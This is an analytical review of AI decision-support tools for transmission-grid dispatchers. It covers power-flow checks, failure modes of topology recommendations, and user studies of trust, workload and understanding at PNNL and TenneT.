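The main argument for a single recommendation is that a dispatcher may have only minutes to act during an overload, when the problem is already clear. Marot and colleagues point out that people can keep only a few pieces of information in mind at once and tend to look for more even when it won't change their decision.

A single recommendation can also be hard to reject. Marot and colleagues list anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first thing seen, among the biases that affect dispatchers. A dispatcher who rejects the only recommendation has to find an alternative alone, with less time left. A ranked list, like enliteAI's, includes alternatives, but a dispatcher in a hurry may take the one at the top.

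One argument for presenting several options is that the objectives conflict, as in the coupler example. Viebahn and colleagues let the dispatcher choose between lower loading and less switching. The dispatcher may also know something that was not available when the tool ran, for instance that a substation's staff are busy all morning.

A second argument, from Leyli-abadi and colleagues, is that evidence for and against a range of options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, because dispatchers have to use their own expertise. This is plausible, but the researchers don't measure reliance with either kind of interface. Comparing options also doesn't reveal an error they all share. If the forecast fails to predict a cloudless afternoon, every strategy in the table will show too little solar power.

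More options also take longer to study. If a dispatcher needed, say, three minutes for each of 25 strategies, reading them all would take 75 minutes. That might be acceptable the evening before, but in the earlier example of two lines to a city, line A tripped 10 minutes after its first overload reading. With TenneT's shortlist, dispatchers do most of this work at a quieter time, before they need the strategies.

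Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, argue that the right number depends on how close the problem is. They held two sessions in TenneT's control room, where dispatchers thought aloud as they reasoned about decisions, and designed a different way of working for each time frame:

- **In real time**, the goal is one plan. After an unplanned outage, the dispatcher limits the search to one region and to plans that take less than five minutes. The software optimises within those limits, and the dispatcher chooses a plan.
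- **During the day**, the goal is a set of plans that can be put into effect one after another. The dispatcher notices that one substation setting appears in most of the good strategies, fixes it, and asks for the best addition at a second substation. The software reruns the studies as forecasts change and notifies the dispatcher if the plan becomes less effective.
- **The day before**, the goal is a group of plans for each plausible forecast. The dispatcher picks two forecasts that differ, gets strategies for both, and has the software test each forecast's strategies against the other. The dispatcher may then wait before implementing anything.

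Koster and colleagues propose a redesign of GridOptions with a timeline of the next 48 hours, an area for the dispatcher's saved strategies, and a list of the optimisations requested so far. They have not yet tested it with users. In the existing GridOptions, dispatchers cannot send a strategy back with a new constraint.

A prototype from RWTH Aachen University lets the user confirm, edit, add or forbid topology actions and then run the optimiser again. The prototype reuses earlier calculations, and the user can fix the topology for some hours and leave it open for others. *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026), which describes the prototype, lists 14 constraints on topology actions, only four of which a typical optimiser can directly handle. The other ten include switch wear, staff availability and the work of checking an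 unfamiliar topology.

They tried it on a synthetic 120-node grid modelled on the German grid expected in 2037. Over 12 winter hours, the optimiser's first plan reduced the objective, mainly the cost of congestion management, by 47.3%. But it needed 76 topology actions, which they did not expect dispatchers to accept. In the last seven hours, the plan kept alternating between two similar topologies. Using either one for all seven hours raised the objective by at most 0.5%. An objective that ignores the effort of switching does not penalise this alternation, but a person can spot it in a table.

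The case study shows that the editing works, but Gardner and colleagues do not mention any dispatcher taking part. Their prototype also cannot yet display the flows after the worst outage, which a dispatcher would need in order to check the N-1 rule.

### How far has each assistant got?

| Assistant | What produces the advice | What the user does | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE's 2020 proposal | Several kinds of AI | Works through a list of tasks | Concept |
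| enliteAI's assistant | Learned agent with tree search | Tests and selects from a ranked list | Demonstration on a simulated grid |
| InteractiveAI in AINETUS | Mainly learned agents | Adopts or ignores suggestions | Research prototype |
| GridOptions | Search and optimisation | Compares strategies for a whole day | In use in TenneT's control room |
| Elia Group's tool | Search and optimisation | Reviews a varied selection of topologies | Tests on real operational data |
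| RWTH Aachen's interface | Optimisation | Edits the plan and reruns the optimiser | Prototype, one case study |
| eGridGPT | Language model and simulation | Asks questions, reviews the advice | Research project |
| RTE's language-model software | Language model and simulation | Approves a plan, reviews the results | Preliminary tests |

GridOptions has gone furthest into practical use. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call it one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a TSO's control room. *User experience evaluation of an AI-based decision-support tool for power grid congestion* reports on a study that included all its users, and a later section covers the results. However, Viebahn and colleagues describe the first deployment as a minimum viable product and do not report how often dispatchers chose one of its strategies over their own.

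LF Energy, which hosts AINETUS, classes it as a sandbox-stage project. Bessa planned to combine its components on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026, and LF Energy recommends that TSOs check the agents in Grid2Op before using them in operations. So the assistants that use learned agents are still in simulation and research.

The wider market is not much further along. NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation* (2025) drew on interviews with six vendors and nine TSOs in Europe, the United States, Asia and Australia. It found no complete tool that handles overloads, voltage and stability together, and a wide usability gap for control-room staff. Only a few TSOs had begun to use machine learning for topology, and NESO described their work as early but promising. NESO plans to develop and introduce a complete tool over ten years.

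## What makes a recommendation bad, and what can a dispatcher check?

A dispatcher can easily reject a recommendation if its fault is already visible on the screen, but most faults are harder to see. The table lists faults from most to least visible.

| Fault | Example | Does a power-flow simulation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate overload | A split pushes a line to 115% of its limit | Yes |
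| Breach of the N-1 rule | All lines are within their limits, but losing one would overload another | Only if the simulation includes the outages |
| Dead end | The action works now, but by evening no remedy can start in time | Only if someone simulates the later hours and the remedies left by then |
| False input | The forecast has too little wind, or the grid model shows a switch in the wrong position | No, if the simulation uses the same data |
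| Breach of procedure | The flows are fine, but the substation has no staff that morning, or the neighbouring control room knows nothing about the switch | Mostly not |

This order does not reflect how much damage each problem can cause. A line at 115% needs attention within minutes, but a dispatcher who simulates the action will see the overload in advance. The dispatcher may not notice a false input until the real flows differ from the predicted ones.

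### What a power-flow simulation computes

The main check is the power-flow simulation dispatchers already run before they act. Its inputs are the position of every switch, the power entering or leaving the grid at each node, and the voltages the generators maintain. It searches for a set of voltages at which the power arriving at every node equals the power leaving it.

Each voltage has a magnitude $v$ and an angle $\theta$, which measures how far its wave runs ahead of the others. Power flows mainly from nodes that are ahead to nodes that are behind. On a line between nodes $i$ and $j$, the flow is

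$$P_{ij} = g\,v_i^2 - g\,v_i v_j\cos\theta_{ij} + b\,v_i v_j\sin\theta_{ij},$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the difference between the two angles, and $g$ and $b$ are fixed electrical properties of the line. A similar equation gives the reactive power, which delivers no energy but still uses some of the line's capacity. Nobody can solve these equations directly for a whole grid. The solver starts from a guess, measures how far each node is from balance, and corrects the voltages until the mismatch is close to zero. The voltages then give the current on every line.

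An N-1 check repeats this calculation for every outage on a list. For the Elia Group's tool, Westerbeck and colleagues report a full run that covered 789 outages for a single topology. The result depends on which outages are on the list. One of the two TSOs testing the tool requires that a topology not worsen the effects of losing a busbar, while the other currently excludes busbar outages.

The N-1 check also helps agents. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) compares rule-based and learned agents and reports that a rule-based agent scored significantly better on the L2RPN measure with an N-1 strategy, even though the competition does not require one.

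### The fast version and the full version

The full calculation, called AC power flow, is too slow for a large search, so tools such as GridOptions search with the DC approximation instead. It assumes that every voltage magnitude is at its nominal value, that angle differences are small, and that lines have no losses. The equation above then shrinks to

$$P_{ij} = b\,\theta_{ij}.$$

The grid still runs on alternating current; the name comes from the resemblance to direct-current equations.

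An invented case shows what the approximation can miss. The DC calculation puts 95 MW on a line that can carry 100 MVA at normal voltage (MVA counts active and reactive power together), so the line appears to be at 95% of its limit. The full calculation finds 40 MVAr of reactive power as well, and a voltage 5% below normal. The current is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{95^2 + 40^2}}{0.95} \approx 108.5\%$$

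of the limit, and the line is overloaded.

Errors like this are common among the topologies that a search selects. On one of Westerbeck and colleagues' two grids, only 16.9% of the candidates from the DC search passed the full check. A quarter of all candidates failed because the full check found that the overloads were no better than before or that more lines were overloaded, although the DC calculation had shown an improvement. A large share of the others failed because the solver found no solution. This can mean that the voltage would collapse, as Westerbeck and colleagues suspect was often the case, but it can also result from a poor starting guess or bad data. A dispatcher who sees "no solution" can't tell which of these is the cause and has good reason to refuse the recommendation.

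The search evaluated about 512,000 topologies on that grid and kept the ones that looked best, which probably include many that DC errors made look better than they were. The 16.9% therefore does not mean that the DC approximation is wrong five times in six.

Sometimes no correction can make a topology chosen this way safe. Crozier (2025), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness of Mixed Integer DC Optimal Power Flow*, took 13 scenarios on two realistic but synthetic grids and used the DC approximation to find the cheapest set of line switches. In all 13, the full equations had no safe solution for that topology, however the generators and flexible loads were adjusted. Crozier chose the scenarios because the DC approximation fails on them, so they don't show how often this happens. She also searched for other topologies that looked equally cheap, and found at least eight workable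 ones in every scenario. This is another reason to generate several options, provided that someone runs the full check on each.

Crozier estimates that ignoring losses typically causes errors of under 5% and considers voltage the bigger problem. *Improving Operational Feasibility in Large-Scale Power System Planning* (2026) found that including losses did the most to make solutions workable, but it studied which equipment to build, not which switch to open. Finer approximations can help. *Identifying Best Candidates for Busbar Splitting* (2025) uses one that keeps an estimate of voltage and reports that its results typically satisfy the full equations.

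A dispatcher therefore needs to know which calculation produced the loadings on the screen. GridOptions and the Elia Group's tool both run the full calculation before they display a topology. But NESO found that vendors had mostly built linear models of thermal limits and left voltage largely unexplored.

### An action that fails two hours later

This example uses invented numbers and the DC approximation. A wind farm and a solar park feed one substation, and four lines run from there to a city. While the coupler is closed, lines A1 and A2 each carry three times as much power as B1 and B2. Every line has a limit of 100 MW.

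At 14:00 each plant produces 90 MW. No line carries more than 68 MW, but if A1 trips, A2 will carry three fifths of the total, or 108 MW. To meet the N-1 rule again, an assistant recommends opening the coupler, which would put the wind farm, A1 and A2 on one busbar and the solar park, B1 and B2 on the other. If a line then trips, the other line on its busbar will carry the 90 MW from the plant there. The dispatcher simulates the split with every outage, and it passes.

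By 16:00 the wind has picked up and the sun is going down.

| Time | Wind | Solar | Coupler | Highest flow, all lines in service | Highest flow after one outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 90 MW | 90 MW | Closed | 67.5 MW | 108 MW |
| 14:00 | 90 MW | 90 MW | Open | 45 MW | 90 MW |
| 16:00 | 120 MW | 60 MW | Open | 60 MW | 120 MW |
| 16:00 | 120 MW | 60 MW | Closed | 67.5 MW | 108 MW |

The worst outage is now more severe with the split than without it, but closing the coupler would still leave A2 exposed to 108 MW. No other split with two lines on each busbar helps, because the wind farm's 120 MW would always end up on one line after an outage. The dispatcher has to close the coupler, cut the wind farm's output by at least 14 MW, and replace that power from a plant in the city. If the only such plant takes two hours to start, someone needed to give the start order at 14:00.

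Opening the coupler was a good move at 14:00. The recommendation was bad because it left out the order to the power plant, and a simulation of 14:00 could not show that omission. A simulation of 16:00 would have shown the 120 MW. To find the dead end, the dispatcher would also have had to simulate the remedies available at 16:00 and check how long each takes to start.

Tools differ in how far ahead they look. GridOptions shows loadings for every hour of the day, while Westerbeck and colleagues tested their tool on a single time step per grid. They warn that the same search gives vastly different results at other time steps.

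### When the simulator repeats the mistake

Suppose the forecast available at 14:00 had put the wind farm at 95 MW for 16:00. The dispatcher could have simulated 16:00 with each outage, and A2 would have peaked at 95 MW. The recommendation would have passed this check and still failed two hours later. A second simulator reading the same forecast could catch an error in the first solver, but not one in the forecast.

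Recommendations are often based on flawed inputs. Viebahn and colleagues write that the day-ahead data for GridOptions is "usually flawed", partly because of forecast uncertainty, and propose later retesting strategies on real-time measurements with the control room's own solver. NESO warns that input data and the alignment of grid models can strongly affect the accuracy of topology tools.

Forecast error also limits how finely a dispatcher should compare options. On one grid that Westerbeck and colleagues studied, the best topology cut the overloads from 2,637 MW to 905 MW with two splits and two line disconnections. A simpler topology with only the two disconnections cut them to 918 MW. The 13 MW difference barely exceeds typical forecast errors, so Westerbeck and colleagues expect that dispatchers would usually choose the simpler topology.

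A dispatcher can more usefully check how wrong the forecast can be before the action fails. In the invented example, the split is safe as long as the wind farm produces no more than 100 MW. A forecast of 95 MW leaves a margin of 5 MW, which is small for a wind forecast two hours ahead. A dispatcher who sees that margin can call on the plant in the city as a precaution, or at least watch the wind. Errors in the grid model are harder to test this way, because somebody first has to suspect a particular switch or line rating.

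### What the power-flow check leaves out

Even a full calculation with perfect data covers only part of what a dispatcher has to consider. It does not test dynamic stability or give the short-circuit current, the surge into a fault that circuit breakers must be able to interrupt. Gardner and colleagues list four constraints that an optimiser can include directly: current and voltage limits, the same limits in neighbouring and lower-voltage grids, whether the grid stays connected, and planned equipment outages. They list ten others that it cannot include directly, such as the order of switching and the requirements for restoring the grid after a blackout. TSOs now meet many of these constraints by keeping to a topology that has worked for years, so any unusual recommendation gives them more to check.

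The order of switching matters because a plan may help only once every switch has operated, as with the two parallel lines earlier, so the states in between need their own simulations. On Westerbeck and colleagues' other grid, no single split or disconnection passed the checks. The simplest topology that worked needed two splits, or one split and two disconnections, and reduced the overloads from 1,269 MW to about 160 MW.

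A plan can also be unacceptable because it takes too much work to carry out. Gardner and colleagues' plan had 76 topology actions. They reduced it to 10 by fixing topologies in the interface and swapping one substation's configuration, which made the objective only 0.2% worse. The final schedule wasn't among the optimiser's original options.

Some researchers want software to learn such unwritten constraints from feedback. Bannmüller, Cunat and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives*, generated 100 topologies within 5% of the lowest cost and ranked them by a criterion the optimiser did not know. They then used the ten best to steer the search for 100 more. The new topologies generally did better on line loading. But on the larger of two test grids, the feedback did not help find topologies whose lines could be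 switched one by one without trouble. The feedback came from formulas standing in for dispatchers, so the study doesn't show whether dispatchers could supply it.

A switch that a dispatcher has correctly simulated as safe can still overload a line if a neighbouring control room changes its own grid at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a line between two TSOs would reach 80% of its limit after the worst outage. Each control room plans a switch that adds 15 percentage points, and each simulates its own switch with the other grid unchanged. Both see 95% and go ahead, so the line would now reach 110% after that outage. A telephone call to compare plans would have revealed the problem.

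### RAND's simulations of many operators using AI

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, models a related problem in which many independent decision-makers adopt AI. The paper has not been formally peer reviewed. It simulates a market, not a control room, and involved no human participants. Its "operators" are power producers, which choose how much to generate, and load aggregators, which choose how much to consume on behalf of customers.

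In each round, the model picks one operator at random to revise its choice. The operator selects action $a$ with probability

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{T u(a')}},$$

where $u$ is the operator's payoff and a higher $T$ makes the best action more likely. Poor choices remain possible but rare. Operators with AI choose from all their possible actions, and those without it only from actions close to their current one. The measure of performance is social welfare, which adds up the benefits of consumption, subtracts the cost of generation, and penalises any mismatch between the two.

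Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each level of adoption, from one to twelve AI-enabled operators of each type. Welfare rose towards its maximum when there were few adopters. It rose faster when there were more, but it then dropped towards a much lower level in a growing number of runs. Operators limited to small changes make small mistakes, but a rare bad choice by an operator with a full range of actions can be very large, and the next operator may be unable to compensate for it.

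The drop comes from the range of actions the model allows, not from anything specific to AI, since the baseline, in which every operator had the full range, had the same drop. Three other versions, in which AI made operators faster, better connected or more likely to pick the best action, did not produce it. A version that limited AI-enabled operators to small changes did not produce it either, although its welfare settled below the maximum. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published results of the model they started from.

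RAND's article for general readers says that operators without AI struggled to make sense of unexpected moves by operators with AI. In the working paper, the simulated operators just follow the formula above and don't interpret anything. The model also leaves out overloaded lines and cascades, so it is weak evidence about grid security. Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight or limiting AI to less critical roles, but they did not simulate an overseer. At most, the simulations suggest that limiting the size of each action makes mistakes easier to correct.

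### What an explanation can add

A dispatcher who receives an action without a reason has to work out its purpose before checking it. An explanation could name the overload and outage the action addresses, the alternatives the software tried, and the forecast it used. For the split at 14:00, it might read: "Protects A2 against the loss of A1. Valid up to 100 MW of wind. Short-circuit currents not checked." The first two statements are about the grid, so the dispatcher can test them, and the third identifies a check that remains to be done.

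Other explanations are about the software. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* analyzes which measurements and regions of the grid matter most to its models' failure predictions. The best model correctly identified the type of failure in 82% of cases and predicted whether the grid would survive in 87%. Such an analysis can help engineers notice when a model depends too heavily on one unreliable measurement, but a dispatcher cannot use it to determine whether the survival prediction for the case on the screen is one of the 13% that are wrong.

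Even an accurate account of an agent's reasons does not show that the grid will behave as expected, because the flows depend on the switches, production and consumption, not on those reasons. Suppose engineers could prove that an agent opened the coupler because A2 would otherwise carry 108 MW after the loss of A1. That reason would be true and sensible, but the split would still fail at 16:00. Even an action chosen at random is safe if the flows stay within their limits and nothing else is wrong with it.

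Explanations are most useful for the faults that a simulation misses, because dispatchers often know things that are not in the data. For example, a dispatcher who reads that a plan assumes 95 MW of wind may have just heard that a front is arriving early.

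## Do dispatchers understand and use the advice?

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and at TenneT have tried assistants with experienced people, collecting the participants' ratings and some measurements of their performance. A dispatcher who rates an assistant as easy to understand may still misunderstand its advice, and neither group reports testing participants' understanding with questions that have right and wrong answers.

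### PNNL's test with one engineer

In 2022 PNNL tested ACAT (the AI-Based Contingency Action Tool), which recommends ways to bring a grid back into compliance with the N-1 rule. Its developers simulated many patterns of production and consumption on one grid, found the limits that each outage would violate, and trained a neural network on the results. When a new problem comes up, an algorithm compares the grid's state with known stable states and works out steps to reach one of them. The network then checks whether those steps would cause new violations, and the steps appear as text on a large monitor. Wenskovitch and colleagues rated ACAT's technical maturity at level 3 of 9 because it covered only one grid with a fixed topology.

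Only one person took part in the test. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes him as a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and knew how control rooms operate in real time. But he had never used the operations manual, ACAT or the test grid (the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard model with 118 nodes). Dispatchers, by contrast, usually know their grid from years of work on it.

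The test took three part-day sessions in PNNL's replica of a control room. After a day of training, the participant worked through seven scenarios with and without ACAT, never repeating a scenario on the same day. In each scenario, the loss of a line or transformer caused or threatened a violation. He tested remedies on one simulator, then applied his solution on a second that stood in for the real grid.

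Wenskovitch and colleagues give an example of how a dispatcher solves such a problem by hand. The simulator shows that the loss of one line would drop the voltage at a substation to 80% of its nominal value. At that level, the manual requires a remedy within 15 minutes and allows load shedding if the voltage might collapse. The dispatcher looks for a nearby capacitor to raise the voltage and finds none. The nearest generator is off, so the dispatcher asks for it to start. If the voltage would still fall below 92% and no other generator is nearby, the dispatcher disconnects some customers.

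The table compares his first attempt at each scenario without ACAT to his attempt with it. The action penalty combines changes in generator output with switching operations, so a lower penalty means a smaller intervention.

| Scenario | Seconds without ACAT | Seconds with ACAT | Penalty without ACAT | Penalty with ACAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High voltage in the north (easy) | 591 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
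| High voltage in the west (easy) | 462 | 103 | 77 | 296 |
| Overloads after a line loss (easy) | 417 | 630 | 568 | 491 |
| Overload after a transformer loss (medium) | 468 | 918 | 369 | 182 |
| Risk of voltage collapse after a line loss (medium) | 605 | 721 | 448 | 592 |
| Voltage collapse after a transformer loss (medium) | 289 | 148 | 203 | 370 |
| Possible blackout (hard) | 560 | 746 | 565 | 876 |

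He was slower with ACAT in four scenarios and faster in three. In one of those three, he solved the problem from memory in no measurable time. Excluding that scenario, he averaged 467 seconds alone and 544 seconds with ACAT. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few trials by one person, only a very large difference would have been significant.

Practice also affected his times. The grid was new to him, and he got faster over the sessions. He told the researchers that he sped up because he was getting to know the grid, not because he had seen ACAT's recommendation for the same scenario the day before.

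### Did the advice help?

The strongest evidence for ACAT comes from the overload after a transformer loss, where the dispatcher's intervention was half as large with the tool (182, against 369 without it). He scored 285 when he repeated the scenario without ACAT, so practice alone probably does not explain the drop. But he took more than 15 minutes with ACAT, twice as long as without it, and ran more checks, so some of the improvement may come from the extra study. In the easy scenario with overloads, his intervention was 13% smaller with ACAT, even though he used ACAT first. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that the tool objectively helped him in both scenarios.

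That conclusion is hard to support, because he often disregarded the recommendations. The comparison is between having advice on the monitor and not having it, whether or not he followed it, and neither paper counts how many recommendations he followed. His interventions were also clearly larger with ACAT in four scenarios.

In the medium scenario with a voltage collapse, he finished in half the time with ACAT but left the grid in a worse state. On the first simulator, he found a plan that removed every violation. He then left out one of its actions, switching a reactor (a device that lowers voltage), because he was wrongly confident that the rest would be enough. The researchers' violation score, which adds up how far equipment is outside its limits, was 79 at the end, compared with 46 when he worked without ACAT.

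An assistant might have been most useful in the hard scenario. The simulator could not find a solution for the outages, so he had only the manual and, in one of the two attempts, ACAT. He removed every violation with ACAT and nearly every one without it (a violation score of 0.9). He took three minutes longer with ACAT and made a much larger intervention.

### Why he ignored it

One reason he gave was that ACAT identified places by bus number, while dispatchers know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation before he could use it. He also said that interpreting ACAT's output took longer than carrying out his own solution.

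ACAT's recommendations also clashed with normal practice. It often recommended load shedding, rarely recommended more generation, and never recommended switching a line or starting a power plant that was off. The participant solved all seven scenarios without disconnecting any customers. Wenskovitch and colleagues describe his behaviour as disuse, but refusing to disconnect customers when there is another remedy is correct. They did not assess ACAT's recommendations one by one, so the test can't show how much of his refusal was under-reliance and how much was good judgement.

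After each trial with ACAT he rated his trust in it on the five-point questionnaire. After trials without it, he rated the operating procedures instead. In five of the seven scenarios he rated ACAT lower on every component of trust. His averages in those five were between 1.73 and 2.29 for ACAT and between 3.00 and 3.33 for the procedures. (The shorter paper has "five of the six scenarios" but then describes two exceptions, which fits seven.)

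After the first scenario, he rated ACAT's reliability, competence and understandability about as highly as those of the procedures. His ratings of ACAT dropped after the second scenario, the hard one, and hardly changed after that. He gave these ratings even though he said he had seen too little of ACAT to judge how reliable it was.

### Understanding and workload in the PNNL test

Four of the statements on the questionnaire were about understanding:

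| Statement, shortened | Average rating |
|---|---|
| I know what will happen the next time I use ACAT | 2.57 |
| I understand how ACAT will assist me with decisions | 1.86 |
| I know how to use ACAT to make decisions | 2.57 |
| It is easy to follow what ACAT does | 2.43 |

All four ratings are below the midpoint of 3, so he did not feel he understood the tool. The researchers did not check whether he was right, though they could easily have tested the first statement by showing him a new outage and asking what ACAT would recommend. He might have done better than his ratings suggest, since he had noticed that ACAT favoured load shedding.

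His ratings of his own performance are a reason to be careful with self-reports. On the NASA Task Load Index (TLX), a standard workload questionnaire, he gave himself the highest possible mark for performance in every scenario, including the one in which he left out the reactor.

The two measures of workload did not agree either. On the questionnaire, he reported little effort with or without ACAT. The researchers also recorded his heartbeat, because the intervals between beats usually become more regular when people work harder mentally. By that measure, he worked harder with ACAT in at least three of the six scenarios with enough data. For the overload after a transformer loss, the heart data showed a higher workload without ACAT, but he reported more mental demand and effort with it.

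The test helped developers by revealing the problem with bus numbers and the bias towards load shedding before anyone had put ACAT into a control room. But it is very weak evidence about how dispatchers in general would respond to advice, and Wenskovitch and colleagues planned a larger study with several engineers.

### PNNL's 2023 results

*Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023) reports a series of experiments with operations engineering staff on the same 118-bus grid. It proposes new scores for the state of the grid and the actions people take. The grid score uses Weber's law, which holds that the smallest change people can notice is proportional to the starting level. The experiments combine these scores with measures of trust and workload, as in the 2022 test.

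According to the abstract, the participants reduced the total violation score in 85% of scenarios. In 57%, a person with the AI tool needed an intervention no larger than the participant without it. In 83%, the person with the tool needed a smaller intervention than the tool alone.

The 57% overstates how often the tool helped, because it includes ties, and a participant who ignores the advice and repeats an earlier solution produces a tie. In 2022, for example, the engineer's action penalty for the high voltage in the west was the same with ACAT as in a repeat without it. In the other 43% of scenarios, the person intervened more with the tool than without it.

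The 83% figure is more informative. People with the tool usually found a smaller intervention than the one it recommended, so they were evidently not just accepting its advice. This fits the engineer's complaint about unnecessary load shedding. None of the three figures measures whether participants understood why the tool recommended what it did.

The abstract doesn't give the number of participants, and the experiments may overlap with the 2022 test. Six of the seven authors worked on both, and the tool is apparently the same. The 57% figure fits four of seven scenarios, and 83% fits five of six. Wenskovitch and colleagues also took their penalty scores from an Anderson paper that was then under review. However, the abstract mentions "operations participants" in the plural. Until the overlap is clear, counting the two as independent evidence would be a mistake.

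### TenneT's evaluation of GridOptions

TenneT's study has better participants because it included all eight users of GridOptions, the tool that compares strategies for a whole day, and all eight were senior dispatchers. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes sessions in the control room with one dispatcher at a time. Two of the five researchers were at TenneT, including Viebahn, who had helped to develop the tool.

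In the first round, all eight dispatchers filled in a questionnaire about trust and acceptance and did a cognitive walkthrough. In the second round, the researchers recorded three of them using the tool freely for a few broader tasks, after which the three rated the workload and the tool's usability. The researchers chose two who had excelled in the walkthrough, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the ratings, and added a third who had done less well as a check.

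| Measure | Score, 0 to 100 | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Task success in the walkthrough | 90 | 8 |
| Trust and acceptance | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (0 is lowest) | 0.0 | 3 |
| Match with the expected steps | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between dispatchers | 99.3 | 3 |

### What the walkthrough tested

Viebahn and colleagues tested GridOptions with a cognitive walkthrough, in which the researcher splits a task into small steps, lists the correct action for each, and watches whether the user finds it. For each of 11 steps, a dispatcher could succeed alone, succeed with help, or fail. No dispatcher failed a step. Four completed every step alone, two asked a question only in the last steps, about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often.

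(The paper gives a standard deviation of 6.1 for the score of 90. If four of the eight scored 100, the other four must have averaged 80, and the standard deviation must be at least 10. The 6.1 is probably another measure of spread, such as the standard error.)

The score therefore measures whether dispatchers can operate the interface. This takes some understanding, because they have to read a table correctly to find the overloaded hours. But they could complete every step without knowing why a strategy lowers the load on a line, or how much more solar power the strategy could handle before it failed.

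The recordings of the three dispatchers show what using the tool involves. Viebahn and colleagues divide it into 20 steps:

- **Starting (steps 1–4).** The dispatcher decides to analyse the next day, opens the tool and chooses the data.
- **Finding the problem (steps 5–10).** The dispatcher looks at the default strategy, notes the hours with congestion, and opens a detailed table to see which lines are overloaded and by how much.
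- **Solving it (steps 11–20).** The dispatcher adds other strategies to the overview, picks the best, checks its details in the same way, and opens a substation drawing to see which switches to operate.

A match score of 100 means that the dispatchers did only what the designers expected. A dispatcher's understanding matters most at step 14, the decision about which strategy is best. The score records that this decision took place at the expected point, but not whether the dispatcher chose well.

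The three dispatchers differed only in the last two steps, which they sometimes skipped because they already knew the switching actions. This is the strongest sign of understanding in the study, since it comes from what the dispatchers did and not from a rating. They probably knew the actions because TenneT has a fixed shortlist of familiar strategies, and they would presumably go back to the drawing for an unfamiliar topology.

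### Workload, usability and trust at TenneT

Viebahn and colleagues had the three dispatchers rate the tool on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire of five positive and five negative statements. The dispatchers found the tool easy to use and quick to learn. Among the positive statements, they gave the lowest ratings, 3 to 4 out of 5, to how well it was integrated.

The tool's average score of 91.7 comes from three of the eight participants. Nobody asked the other five to score it. Two of the three had found the tool easiest to use, so the average for all eight could well be lower. For example, it would be 72 if the remaining five had scored the tool at 60.

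All three dispatchers must have given the lowest possible workload rating, since the score is 0.0 with no variation. That is a good result for the tool in a quiet session, but it leaves no room to detect differences. A dispatcher on a real shift may also be following two overloads and answering the telephone. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that a more stressful situation might give other results.

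The trust questionnaire went beyond trust in GridOptions to cover the dispatchers' familiarity with AI tools, their general confidence in them, and their willingness to use one every day. The dispatchers had little experience with AI tools, were neutral about relying on them, and differed on how much transparency they needed. Their positive view of what AI could do for their work produced the score of 69.2, which Viebahn and colleagues call moderate.

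PNNL and TenneT adapted the same trust questionnaire, but the gap between their ratings can't show which design users trust more. On a scale from 0 to 100, the PNNL engineer's average ratings of ACAT in the five scenarios would be between 18 and 32. He rated one early prototype immediately after using it, while much of TenneT's questionnaire was about AI tools in general.

The study did not test dispatchers without GridOptions, so it doesn't show whether the tool leads to better or faster decisions. Viebahn and colleagues present the scores as a baseline for later versions. They did not measure reliance on the tool, and the test included no poor advice.

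### How dispatchers work with the tool on a normal day

Koster's (2025) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, gives a rare look at the tool alongside everything else on a dispatcher's desk. Koster observed eight dispatchers in a TenneT control room during the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next, and spoke with four of them. TenneT did not allow photographs or recordings, so the evidence is handwritten notes from the equivalent of one working day.

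The dispatchers consulted GridOptions to compare its strategies with their own judgement. As with their other tools, they checked its output against several other sources. Before acting, they compared forecasts with live measurements, weather, electricity prices and maintenance schedules, and ran their own simulations. Koster attributes this checking to the dispatchers' responsibility for the outcome, and to tools that show a problem without explaining its cause.

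GridOptions could not help with one event during the visit. The load on one line rose to 110% of its limit, although the forecast had shown no congestion there. The senior dispatcher watched it and looked for a backup. At 120% he tested two ways of rerouting the power, but neither was enough. Redispatch would have taken too long to help immediately, so he isolated a section of the grid. This removed the overload, but that section no longer met the N-1 rule. He then arranged redispatch with two producers as a longer-term remedy. While waiting, he found that the cause was a plant that had declared an output of 0 MW but was producing 70 MW.

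Koster's account of this event does not mention GridOptions. GridOptions uses the same forecast data, so its strategies would also have left out the 70 MW. The forecasts were also updated only every one to three hours, which the dispatchers said limited their value in real time.

Dispatchers want less information during an overload than when the grid is calm. During an overload, they sometimes watched only the bar charts of line loading, and Koster found that information about longer-term issues got in the way. When things were calm, they looked for causes and compared sources. Even a clear explanation may therefore go unread during an emergency, though a dispatcher would gladly have read it the evening before.

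### Two-way teaming, so far on paper

Koster and colleagues' 2026 paper grew out of the thesis and proposes a different way of working with the software for each time frame. Its two think-aloud sessions, apparently the two half-shifts in the thesis, covered how dispatchers currently make decisions. Nobody used the proposed system, because it exists only as a prototype of the screen.

Instead of a user test, the paper by Koster and colleagues contains step-by-step scenarios of how a dispatcher would use the system. In the same-day scenario, for example, the dispatcher reviews the results of each round of optimisation and finally judges the plan effective. The imagined dispatcher reads every result correctly and always knows what to ask for next, so Koster and colleagues assume the understanding that a user test would have to measure.

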